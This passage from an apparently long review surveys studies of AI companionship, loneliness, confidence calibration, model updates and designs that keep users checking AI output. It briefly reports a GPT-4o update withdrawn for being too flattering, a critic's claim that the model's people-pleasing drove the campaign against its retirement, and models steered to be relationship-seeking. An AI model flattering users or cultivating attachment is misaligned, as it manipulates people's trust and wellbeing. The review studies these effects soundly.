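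Each conversation had only three exchanges, so this is a study of first impressions. People may feel differently about an assistant after a month.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested that with 2,028 UK adults, who talked with an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers varied how much it behaved like someone seeking a relationship, for example by joking, expressing emotions and taking a personal interest in the user. They did this by changing the numbers that the model computes internally as it processes text:

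new values = old values + λ × v

where *v* is a direction that makes replies more relationship-seeking and λ sets the dose. At λ = 1 the model was very warm and personal, and at λ = −1 it was cold and formal. Each participant got one of five doses. The researchers also decided at random whether people discussed personal matters or UK policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations.

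In the first session, people rated the warmer, relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to four points because ratings of the warm versions had fallen and ratings of the cold ones had risen. People found the two kinds equally helpful throughout. Training on ratings from single conversations would therefore give warmth more weight than people give it in the long run.

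Although liking declined, attachment didn't. People who used the relationship-seeking versions were on average six points sadder when each week's conversations ended. This sadness rose over the month in every group, and slightly faster with the warmer versions. At the end, people who had used those versions also reported more interest in future AI companionship. Kirk and colleagues compare this to a pattern psychologists have described in addiction, in which people keep wanting something they enjoy less and less.

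The evidence that wanting grew is weaker than the evidence that liking fell. The rise in sadness came mostly from the last week, when people were about to lose daily access to the AI, and they could have been sad about losing it without having wanted it more each week.

Kirk and colleagues also report that 23% of people came to want the AI more while liking it less. We would expect about 25% to show this pattern if each person's liking and wanting had gone up or down at random, so the comparison between groups is more informative. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a colder one, about one more person showed the pattern.

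None of this had a detectable effect on people's social lives. After four weeks, people who had used a warm version scored about the same on a combined measure of loneliness and social connection as people who had used a cold one. People who had discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who had discussed policy.

### Does closeness keep growing?

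In Akbulut and colleagues' five-day Google DeepMind study of relationship advice, people felt closer to the assistant with each session, whether or not it was personalised. They also described their conversations as increasingly deep and intimate, and revealed more about themselves each time. This self-disclosure increased fastest among people whose assistant remembered earlier conversations, although they didn't describe their conversations as more intimate than others did.

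After the five days, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend, an acquaintance or an expert. Akbulut and colleagues also say that people became less comfortable asking other people, except in the group whose assistant had a profile of them drawn from a questionnaire. They suggest that such a profile makes the assistant seem more like a machine, and so less like a substitute for a friend.

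That would be an important result, but the main estimates compare comfort with people to comfort with chatbots after the study, so they don't directly show how far comfort with people fell. The study also lacked a comparison group that used no AI, so five days of questions about difficult relationships could themselves have made people warier of asking anyone.

Experiments have produced conflicting results on how this sense of connection changes over time. Ibrahim and colleagues found that people felt more understood by the AI over three weeks, even though it had no memory of earlier conversations. Kirk and colleagues found that feelings of connection and understanding fell by about 1.7 points a week in every group. Kirk's participants used an older and smaller model, and half of them were debating government policy. Either difference might explain the conflicting results, but no study has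 tested this.

### Two weeks without an assistant

An assistant could also affect people's relationships by answering questions that they would otherwise have asked each other. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this by randomly assigning 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for new messages.

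These people used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, not companionship. About 84% said productivity was their most frequent reason for using it, and only about 3% of the collected conversations were about relationships or personal reflection.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group than in the one-day group. For someone of average loneliness, that is like moving from the 50th percentile to the 46th. The fourteen-day group also reported more frequent in-person contact (0.18 standard deviations) and more social support. The researchers found no effect on working time, mood or general well-being.

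In written answers, about 8% of the fourteen-day group described turning to people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from an AI. Some asked relatives for recipes or discussed ideas with colleagues. Without her assistant, Dorota would probably ask the owner what to offer a customer, and the two of them might then talk about something else. But 42% of the answers described little or no change in people's social lives.

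This is consistent with Ibrahim and colleagues' finding that time with others stayed the same, because they compared two assistants, while Zhao and colleagues compared having an assistant with not having one. An assistant could replace some conversations with people regardless of how agreeable it was.

There are several reasons to be cautious about the result:

- Participants knew which group they were in. Someone who gives up AI for two weeks may expect to feel better, and loneliness and contact were both self-reported.
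- The fourteen-day group could earn an $80 bonus for complying, while the one-day group got less than $6. Perhaps partly for that reason, 26% of the one-day group left before the final survey, compared with 14% of the other group. Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they adjusted for this, but they can't know what the missing people would have answered.
- Everyone had agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week, so the study left out people who would have found that hardest.

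The follow-up is harder to interpret. Two weeks after the break, loneliness was still 0.16 standard deviations lower in the fourteen-day group. That group reported using AI less than the other group, but the ChatGPT records that about half of the participants shared showed no significant difference. If using AI had directly caused the loneliness, we would expect the gap to shrink once people went back to it. The fourteen-day group may have kept up new routines, such as phoning a friend, or something else about the two-week challenge may have made them feel better.

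People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer benefited more from the break, but people who used AI for more minutes a day didn't. The researchers suggest that assistants become part of people's routines over time. The result fits a slow change in habits, but early users may differ from later ones in other ways.

An older trial shows why taking assistants away at random is useful. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Those who used it for longer each day ended up lonelier and socialised less, even after the researchers accounted for how lonely and sociable they had been at the start. But participants chose how long to chat, so the longer use may not have caused these differences. Someone whose friends have just moved away, for example, has more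 time and more reason to chat. Like Kirk and colleagues, Fang and colleagues found a small disadvantage to personal topics. People who had to discuss them were slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything.

### A year with a companion

Apps such as Replika and Character.AI offer chatbots that play the part of a friend or partner. If agreeable chatbots change what people expect from each other, the change should be easiest to see among their users.

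The short experiments mostly find little effect. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), 183 people either chatted with Replika or played word games for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks. Overall, the chatbot had no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. People who saw it as more humanlike reported a greater impact on their relationships, but this measure counted helpful and harmful effects alike. According to a summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a follow-up four weeks later found that the word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot.

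UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial with 296 first-semester students. Some texted with a randomly chosen fellow student, some chatted with a supportive AI "friend", and the rest wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted with another student became less lonely.

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. Timing may explain part of the disagreement. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the UBC trial, told 404 Media that people feel better immediately after talking with an AI, but that the feeling doesn't necessarily last.

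*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over 12 months. On a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their social use of chatbots later became lonelier. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use didn't significantly predict feeling less connected. The link between chatbot use and later loneliness therefore depends on the measure, and Folk and Dunn describe their analysis as exploratory.

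*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who were using chatbots more intensively by then spent less time with others in person and had lower well-being. The researchers interpret this as chatbots replacing human contact, but they measured in-person contact only in the second survey, at the same time as chatbot use, so people may have been chatting more because they had less company. The link was also very weak. When chatbot use was one standard deviation higher, well-being was about 0.02 standard deviations lower by way of reduced contact.

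It is unclear whether people with few friends are at greater risk. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among people with limited social networks who seek emotional support from AI companions. But Ibrahim and colleagues found in their three-week experiment that the strength of people's social networks made no difference to the main results. People with few friends may turn to an AI companion because they already feel worse, which would explain the Stanford result even if the app did no harm.

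*The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) provides the most direct accounts of changed expectations, drawn from diaries and interviews with 16 young adults who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI. Participants said an attentive and accommodating AI partner had made human partners' limitations and demands harder to accept. They also said they had gained confidence, learned to communicate better and worked out what they wanted from a relationship. These accounts could help researchers decide what to measure in a larger study, but a sample of 16 volunteers can't show how common either experience is.

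Some evidence suggests that expectations can carry over from one chatbot to another. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, asked 110 users of AI companions to talk with a plain, unfamiliar chatbot once a week. From the third week, their views of it became more like their views of their own companion. Expectations may carry over less easily to friends, who differ from chatbots much more obviously than chatbots differ from each other. To find out, researchers would need to follow new users and their friends for a year or more and ask both groups how their conversations had changed.

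## Should an assistant behave the same way every time?

Predictable behaviour helps people learn where an assistant fails, but then gives them less and less reason to check for other failures. Dorota, for example, has done the sums herself ever since her assistant got the tax wrong on two invoices. She could learn this because the assistant kept failing in the same place, but its consistency also led her to stop looking up interest rates.

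There are good reasons to keep an assistant's weaknesses consistent and to warn users before changing its character, but none for making it sound equally sure of everything.

### A better model and a worse result

Suppose the assistant drafts 100 invoices. The old model gets 20 wrong, always in the tax, and Dorota fixes all 20 because she redoes the tax every time. Then the developer releases a new model that gets only 10 wrong. Four of those errors are in the tax, but the other six are in the payment dates. The old model never got a date wrong, so Dorota doesn't check the dates.

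| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices the assistant gets right | 80 | 90 |
| Errors that Dorota fixes | 20 | 4 |
| Errors that she misses | 0 | 6 |
| Correct invoices sent | 100 | 94 |

The update hurts Dorota because she knew the old model so well. Someone who never checked anything would go from 80 correct invoices to 90. If a user catches a share *k* of the tax errors and none of the others, the old model lets 20 × (1 − *k*) errors through and the new one lets through 6 + 4 × (1 − *k*), so the update helps anyone who was catching less than 62.5% of the tax errors. A developer who looks only at the average user could release the update without noticing that it harms the most careful ones.

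Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested how updating an AI affects the performance of people working with it in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019). Participants worked with a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, for 150 rounds and learned which cases it got wrong. After 75 rounds, the researchers replaced it with one that was right 85% of the time instead of 80%. Teams improved if the update was *compatible*, meaning it added no errors where the old classifier had been right. If it added such errors, teams got worse, even though the new classifier was more accurate.

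Performance settled again in later rounds, so the disruption may be short when people learn of errors quickly, but Dorota may not learn of a wrong payment date for months.

A simple measure of compatibility is

compatibility = cases both models get right / cases the old model got right

In the invoice example, this is 74/80, or 92.5%. An update can therefore keep most of what the old model got right and still leave a skilled user worse off. Bansal and colleagues also simulated updates in three high-stakes domains and found that training on more data made models more accurate but could leave compatibility surprisingly low.

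Developers can reduce the problem by adding a penalty during training:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases the old model got right

Training adjusts the model to reduce its loss, which measures how wrong it is. A larger λ penalizes new errors more heavily but usually lowers overall accuracy. This trade-off can be worthwhile. A model that got 12 invoices wrong, all in the tax, would be less accurate than the new model in the example, but Dorota would send 100 correct invoices. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) fitted the penalty to individual users and improved the trade-off by 12.7% on average, though the gain ranged from about 4% to 60%. The "users" in that test were groups in a data set, such as husbands and wives, not people working with an AI.

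This is harder for a conversational assistant. The classifier had one task, while an assistant has thousands, and whether a new error matters depends on what each user happens to check. It's more realistic to ask developers to tell people when the model has changed. In the WildChat logs, people who knowingly switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 changed how they worded their requests, so a visible change can make people reconsider a habit.

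OpenAI advises software developers to run representative requests on both the old and new models before switching. Dorota could do the same with old invoices that she knows are correct. If the new model gets 6% of dates wrong, she would have only about a 46% chance of finding an error with ten invoices, and about an 84% chance with 30.

### Right and wrong answers in the same voice

If the firm's owner told Dorota the interest rate was "eight per cent, I think", she would probably look it up. The assistant's draft states an old rate the same way as a current one, so nothing in the wording prompts her to check.

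*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) measured how well the confidence a model expresses matches its accuracy. GPT-4o and two smaller Llama models answered thousands of multiple-choice questions in five languages, including a phrase such as "I think" or "it's definitely" in each answer. When GPT-4o used its most certain wording, it was wrong about 15% of the time, ranging from 11% in English to 18% in Mandarin. The Llama models were wrong 39% and 49% of the time when they used their most certain wording.

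The Llama models were about as accurate when they hedged as when they sounded certain, so users couldn't tell from the tone whether an answer was likely to be right. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when it sounded certain. These models are from 2024, and better models may have improved on this. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (2025) found that larger models' confidence matched their accuracy more closely than smaller models' did, but that larger models were still overconfident on open-ended questions.

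Models rarely use such phrases unless asked, and plain statements may be even riskier. Rathi and colleagues report that people rely more on an answer with no expression of confidence than on an emphatic one. People usually state a fact flatly when they see no reason to doubt it, so readers may take an assistant's plain sentence the same way.

In one study, bilingual participants saw difficult geography questions with only the first few words of an answer, and said whether they would rely on the answer or look it up themselves. They relied less on answers that began with a hedge, but were more likely to ignore a hedge in Japanese than in English. Hedging is normal in Japanese, and most of GPT-4o's Japanese answers contained hedges, so a hedge was a poor warning that a particular answer might be wrong. Because participants never saw a complete answer, tone probably mattered more than it would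 in a real conversation.

Across the main experiments in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people in the US read a model's complete explanations and estimated how likely its answers were to be right. People overestimated the model's accuracy when it used its usual wording. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate.

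As a language model generates text, it computes a probability for each possible continuation. The researchers used these probabilities to measure the models' confidence in their answers, and this measure distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than people could by reading the models' explanations.

The size of the overestimate doesn't carry over to everyday use. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so they got only 50–63% right. The same level of trust might be reasonable for questions that an assistant almost always answers correctly.

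### When a familiar character changes

People also form expectations about an assistant's manner, and some get very upset when it changes. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) studied a change to the companion app Replika in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, partly because minors could access sexual content. The company then removed erotic role-play for users everywhere. Chatbots that had flirted with users the day before now replied "let's change the subject". Seven weeks later, the company let people who had joined before February restore the old version.

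The researchers analysed 12,793 posts from Reddit forums about Replika. After the change, posts rose from about 93 a day to 374, and negative posts from 23 a day to 141. The share of posts mentioning mental-health problems rose from 0.13% (four posts) to 0.65% (63 posts). There was no similar shift in mood at the same time in 2022 or after another Replika update.

This is good evidence that the change upset people on those forums. It is much weaker evidence of how common serious distress was, because upset users are more likely to post, and fewer than 1% of posts after the change mentioned mental health. Users had also lost a feature that many had paid for, so some of the anger had nothing to do with a change of character.

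To separate these causes, the researchers asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. About half imagined that it made their companion cold, and the rest that it changed nothing. People who imagined a cold companion rated how much they would mourn the old one at an average of 51 on a 100-point scale, or 39 if they could switch back. In another experiment, people expected to mourn slightly more after an update that only made the companion better at understanding language (21, compared with 14 for no change). The updates were imaginary, and people are often poor at predicting their feelings, but the results suggest that even an improvement can feel like a loss, and that being able to switch back makes the loss smaller.

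GPT-4o was a general assistant rather than a companion app, and its withdrawal took much longer. It had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5.

| Date | What happened to GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI launches GPT-5 and removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users, then restores it within days as an option for paying users |
| September 2025 | OpenAI confirms that ChatGPT may switch models during sensitive or emotional conversations, whichever model the user chose |
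| 13 February 2026 | OpenAI retires GPT-4o from ChatGPT, after about two weeks' notice |
| 23 October 2026 | Date set for ending developers' access to the original May 2024 version |
| 14 January 2027 | Date set for shutting down the last two versions of the main model available to developers |

When it announced GPT-4o's retirement, OpenAI (2026) reported that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. The share was higher among people who could choose it, because free users no longer had that option. OpenAI added that feedback from GPT-4o's users had shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. But according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT on 11 March, about four months after its release, which gave someone like Dorota little time to learn where it made mistakes.

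Some users objected to losing this kind of knowledge. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 posts from the #Keep4o protest in August 2025. About 13% described depending on GPT-4o for work, and some of these users had spent a long time learning its quirks and which requests suited it. About 27% described an emotional attachment.

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) followed the campaign until March 2026. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, and 28% the lack of an equivalent. Only 11% mentioned personalised help or a shared working history. Wu used GPT-4o mini to sort the posts, so the percentages may not be exact. Both studies covered only people who joined a public campaign.

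Users complained that the newer models were cold and robotic. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of several GPT models, disputes this and suggests that the complaints could reflect grief over a lost attachment rather than a judgement about quality. Both sides could be partly right, because someone who has spent a year adapting their requests to one model may get worse answers from an equally good replacement.

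A developer can also have good reason to change an assistant's character. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports one critic's argument that users' campaign to keep the model showed its danger, because it had become so good at pleasing people that they fought its retirement. But people also protest when they lose something useful, so a protest can't show that the attachment was harmful. Even if it was, advance notice and temporary access to the old version would make the change easier.

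The campaign to keep GPT-4o continued after the model was removed from ChatGPT. In October, *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, described supporters asking OpenAI to publish the model's weights, the numbers people would need to run it themselves. A month later, Blake's *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (2026) reported that users were complaining about the planned retirement of that model.

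### Would an erratic assistant keep people alert?

In the 1993 cockpit experiment, people caught 33% of failures when the automation's reliability was constant and 82% when it varied. This might be a reason to make an assistant less reliable on purpose.

An erratic assistant can make more errors than a steady one and still leave fewer uncaught, if the user catches a large enough share of them. Suppose a steady assistant makes five errors in a hundred answers and the user catches a third of them, leaving about 3.3. If an erratic assistant made ten errors in a hundred answers, the user would have to catch two-thirds of them to leave the same number. Catching 82% would leave only 1.8.

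But Dorota is unlikely to catch 82%. In the cockpit simulation, anyone who looked at the gauges could see a malfunction. If an assistant made mistakes at random, she would have no hint about which letters were wrong and would have to check nearly all of them against outside sources, which would take up much of the time the assistant saves. The additional errors would also be real, and any she missed would reach customers. With seeded errors, whoever plants them knows where they are and can remove them.

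Dorota's skill with the old model would also be of no use if the errors were random. She catches every tax error because she knows to check the tax.

A developer could instead keep accuracy the same and vary only the tone at random. This might hold people's attention for a while, but it would also mislead them. People rely less on hedged answers, so a random "I think" would lead Dorota to check a correct letter, and a random "certainly" would discourage her from checking a wrong one.

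Some unplanned variation is informative. If Dorota asks for the legal interest rate in three new conversations and gets three different figures, she has a good reason to look it up, because answers are more likely to differ when the model is uncertain.

### The same rule, a different tone

An assistant could follow the same rule for expressing confidence even as its confidence varied from answer to answer. It would say "I'm not sure about this date" only when the chance of error was at a certain level, and that level would be about the same in March as in June.

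Suppose 10 of 100 letters contain an error and Dorota has time to check 20. If every letter reads the same and she picks 20 at random, she will find about two of the errors. If the assistant marks 20 letters as doubtful and eight of the errors are among them, she can find those eight by checking the marked letters.

For this to work, the assistant has to separate its doubtful answers from its safe ones. If it said "I'm 90% sure" about all hundred letters and 90 were right, it would be perfectly calibrated, but Dorota would have no more reason to check one letter than another. She would have the same problem if it expressed no doubt about any of them.

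Steyvers and colleagues found some evidence that varied wording can help. They rewrote the explanations to express low, medium or high confidence. When the wording matched the model's internal probability, people's estimates came closer to its real accuracy, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But participants only gave estimates, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have checked the doubtful answers or caught more errors.

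People may also need practice to learn how often a particular assistant is right when it says "probably". Li and Steyvers's participants learned to interpret an overconfident AI, but they had feedback after every round. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) argues that ordinary words suit conversation better than percentages because users rarely ask for a confidence score. It also calls research on such wording underdeveloped and notes that an earlier method for turning phrases into numbers had been validated on just 18 phrases.

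The form of the signal matters too, since some displays tested in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) made people agree with the AI more or check outside sources less.

Marking doubtful answers makes the other answers look safe. In the example, two of the 80 unmarked letters still contain an error. As before, assume a check takes three minutes and catches 80% of errors. If a mistake would waste an hour, checking an unmarked letter saves an average of 1.2 minutes, which is less time than the check takes. The average saving rises to 40 minutes if a mistake would waste 2,000 minutes. Dorota should therefore still check an important letter even when the assistant hasn't marked it as doubtful. The assistant can indicate how likely an error is, but she usually knows more about how serious it would be.

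An update can also change how well the assistant's signals of doubt predict its errors. Suppose that a new model still makes ten errors in a hundred letters and still marks 20 letters as doubtful, but only three of the errors are in the marked letters. If Dorota checks just those, she now misses seven errors instead of two, even though the model is as accurate as before. To catch this, a developer would have to measure the error rates for marked and unmarked output separately before each release.

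## Which designs keep people using their own judgement?

If an assistant marks its doubtful answers, Dorota knows which ones to check, but she still has to do it. Designers and researchers have proposed many ways to get people to check, including making them answer first, giving hints, linking claims to sources, planting errors and handing back some of the work.

Several of these measures helped people catch more errors in experiments. They also take time, and at least one made people reject good advice along with the bad. Most of the tests lasted an hour or less, so there is little evidence on whether the benefits last through months of daily use.

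### Deciding before seeing the advice

*Cognitive forcing* means designing a tool so that people have to think before they see or accept its advice. Doctors and pilots used checklists and pauses for this purpose before Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tried the approach with AI in *To Trust or to Think*.

Researchers showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to swap the ingredient with the most carbohydrate for a similar-tasting one with less. A simulated AI made suggestions, and a quarter of them were wrong. In some versions, the suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. Three other versions forced people either to choose before seeing the suggestion and then reconsider, to wait 30 seconds for it, or to click a button to see it.

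When the AI picked the wrong ingredient to remove, people went along with it 64% of the time if they saw the suggestion at once and 48% of the time with forcing. They picked the right ingredient 8% of the time if they saw the suggestion at once and 27% of the time with forcing. People without AI got the same questions right 49% of the time, so wrong advice made people much less accurate even with forcing.

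Over all the questions, forcing made almost no difference (57% right, compared with 56%). We can work out roughly why. The AI was right on three-quarters of the questions, so

0.75 × accuracy when the AI was right + 0.25 × accuracy when it was wrong = overall accuracy

This gives about 67% with forcing and 72% without it on the questions where the AI was right. People resisted the AI more in general, and they lost most of the gain by rejecting good advice. Forcing therefore makes most sense where following the AI's mistakes would do more harm than making one's own.

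People also found the forcing versions more complex. The session took 15 minutes on average, too short to show how people would behave over weeks of use. By the third week, a user might type any guess just to get past the first screen.

Deciding first takes time, which people at work may not have. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 people to read documents about a local dispute, including some untrustworthy ones, and write an essay defending a decision. They varied how much time people had and when people could use GPT-4o. The table shows the average essay scores, which mainly reflect how many valid arguments people made.

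| Access to the assistant | 10 minutes for the task | 30 minutes for the task |
|---|---|---|
| First third of the time | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third of the time | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 |

When people had ten minutes, those who had to start alone and got the assistant late did worst, and the difference between them and people with early access is unlikely to be due to chance. With 30 minutes, the order reversed, but none of the differences between individual groups was statistically significant. The experiment is good evidence that the best time to consult an assistant depends on how long people have, but weaker evidence that deciding first is better when there is no rush.

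Among people with 30 minutes, those who got the assistant late also wrote less one-sided essays than those without it, while making about as many arguments. People who had the assistant throughout remembered less of the documents than people who never had it. These results suggest that Dorota should work out her own offer on a disputed bill before asking the assistant what she has overlooked, unless the customer is waiting on the phone.

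### Questions about the plan

Many agents show a plan before they start work, and a designer can ask users to think about it before approving the result. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 214 people, who reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group first had to consider what the plan took for granted, and another how the result would differ if a key step changed. A third group got both questions and a fourth got neither.

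In Ghosh and colleagues' study, people who got the question about assumptions accepted faulty drafts least often, and those who got the what-if question accepted them most often. The difference between these two groups was significant, but the difference between the assumptions group and people who got no question was not. Ghosh and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the question about assumptions reduced over-reliance most effectively.

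A second analysis, which adjusted for the task and for differences between participants, suggested the opposite. When people were asked the question about assumptions, their odds of judging a draft correctly were 0.45 times the odds with no question. If people were right 60% of the time without a question, they would be right about 40% of the time with this one. The experiment therefore gives no good reason to add either question.

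Users' opinions were also a poor guide to accuracy. They rated the two questions together as more helpful than the one about assumptions alone, although they judged the drafts no more accurately with both. *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that cognitive forcing made automation bias worse in some studies, possibly because people who have just answered a question about a draft feel they have checked it.

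### Showing doubt and evidence

Users have to do much less when the AI simply displays its uncertainty. The measures that reduce over-reliance, according to Microsoft's (2024) review of about 50 papers, include doubts expressed in the first person, such as "I'm not sure, but", AI self-critiques, and explanations written to help people verify an answer. But in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, showing the AI's confidence as a percentage whenever it was unsure did not detectably improve people's performance over an explanation alone.

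A designer can go further and put the evidence next to the answer. Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), in *PaperTrail*, built an interface that splits an assistant's answer into separate claims and matches each one to passages in the source papers. It highlights unsupported claims and lists points from the papers that the answer left out. Twenty-six NASA researchers used it for one task and an ordinary interface with citations for another. In each task, they edited an AI-written draft of about 300 words on research about missions to Mars.

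People trusted the AI less with the detailed evidence, at 3.68 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.22. But they kept about as much of its text. The researchers measured reliance as

reliance = 1 − (word edits / words in the longer version)

after leaving out common words such as "the". Someone who changed nothing would score 1. The average was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with ordinary citations, a difference that could easily be chance.

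More than half of the participants mentioned lacking time. They had about 20 minutes per task, the system was slow, and they rated PaperTrail as less usable. One said the time limit had made them depend on the AI more. So people can become more suspicious of an answer and still not have time to act on that suspicion.

The reliance score also treats keeping a correct sentence the same as keeping a wrong one, so we can't tell from the study whether participants should have edited more. A test with errors added on purpose would show whether the evidence helped people find the sentences that needed changing.

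Links to evidence may work better when people can follow them quickly. Dorota could open a one-page contract from a link in a few seconds, whereas the NASA researchers had four technical papers of 11 to 16 pages each. Martin-Boyle and colleagues describe earlier research in which Kim and co-authors found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources they could check reduced reliance on wrong ones.

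### Hints in place of answers

An assistant can give a hint instead of a direct answer, leaving the last step to the user. In tests that Martin-Boyle and colleagues summarise, removing direct answers reduced over-reliance but often took people longer, and it didn't reliably make them better at judging when to rely on the AI.

*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two experiments with a milder version. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Everyone got a suggested solution, along with a full explanation, a partial one or none. Partial explanations reduced reliance on incorrect suggestions, perhaps because people had to work out the missing part and noticed when it didn't fit the suggestion.

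The long-term evidence for hints is better than for most of the other measures. In both the school experiment by Bastani and co-authors and the three-month chess experiment, limited help had better results than answers on request. However, the coaching result from the four-week study of news headlines was only a correlation.

The chess experiment is also a reason to be cautious about short tests. In Buçinca and colleagues' 15-minute session, one of the forcing designs that reduced over-reliance was hiding the suggestion behind a button. The chess students also had to ask for the best move, but over three months they asked more and more often. A small obstacle may slow people down at first, until they get used to it.

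Hints suit people who want to learn something or keep a skill, but not someone who just needs a reminder letter sent by noon.

### Why warnings wear out

A warning is easy to add, and a simple disclaimer that stayed on the screen reduced reliance in at least one experiment that Martin-Boyle and colleagues cite. But people respond less and less to something that keeps appearing without consequence, which psychologists call *habituation*.

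Anthony Vance and colleagues tracked this process over days and weeks in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018). They first recorded people's brain activity and eye movements during repeated security warnings over a five-day working week. Attention fell with repetition and partly recovered overnight. The researchers then followed people for three weeks as they installed apps on their own phones. Some of the apps asked for risky permissions, and by the end people heeded the warnings much less. The decline was a good deal smaller when the warnings looked different each time.

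People also learn that most warnings are unnecessary. Suppose that five of an agent's 1,000 actions are dangerous. If the agent asks permission for every action, the user should refuse only one request in 200, and being asked doesn't help the user tell which one. If it asks about only 50 actions, including four of the dangerous ones, the user should refuse one request in 12 or 13. The user then has far fewer requests to read and more reason to read each one, though the agent takes the fifth dangerous action without asking.

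Changing a warning's appearance can slow habituation, but it doesn't make the warning more informative. Anthropic's testers were less likely to catch a dangerous command after seeing many harmless requests. Brighter colours might have kept them looking at each request for longer, but nearly all the requests would still have been harmless. *Who Does What?* mentions a similar "alert fatigue" among physicians.

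### Learning from mistakes, real and planted

People need to know which of an assistant's answers were wrong before they can adjust how much they rely on it, so *outcome feedback* is an obvious design to try. At work, someone has to collect that feedback. Yu and colleagues, who studied people reviewing code written by agents, suggest a dashboard that shows reviewers their approval rate next to the defects later found in the code, but they haven't tested it.

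Outcome feedback takes little effort from the user, but it arrives late and is often one-sided. Dorota will probably hear from customers she overcharges but not from those she undercharges. If she learned only from complaints, she would think that the assistant's mistakes were all overcharges. To avoid this, she would have to check some letters that nobody complained about.

Trainers can also let people see an automated aid fail before the real work starts. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this in 2008 with 24 people who ran a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. During training, some people saw the aid give wrong diagnoses, while the others were only told that it could make mistakes. Those who had seen it fail later checked more of the information needed to verify a diagnosis.

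The trainees still didn't check everything, which fits Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training doesn't prevent automation bias. But the result suggests that experiencing a failure changes people's behaviour more than a warning to be careful. The laboratory study was small, and nobody has followed such trainees through a year of error-free results on the job.

Airports keep testing screeners while they work. Software adds images of guns, knives and bombs to X-rays of real luggage, then shows a message saying the threat was a test. Screeners almost never see a real bomb, and people are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. In a 2005 laboratory search task by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

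In later experiments, Wolfe's group found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people keep finding rare ones afterwards. This is a good reason to plant errors in bursts as well as spread them thinly. The drawback is more false alarms, because people who expect to find targets are more likely to report ones that aren't there.

Planted errors are unusual among these measures because people have worked with them daily for years, as airport screeners do with test images of bombs. But real bombs are so rare that an airport can't easily measure whether the test images help screeners find them.

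The method would also need changes for an assistant. A knife is visible in an X-ray, but Dorota would have to look up an interest rate in a letter to know it was out of date. If she missed a planted rate, she would learn that she had stopped looking rates up, and finding it would reward her for checking. The software would have to correct the planted rate before the letter went out.

### Doing some of the work by hand

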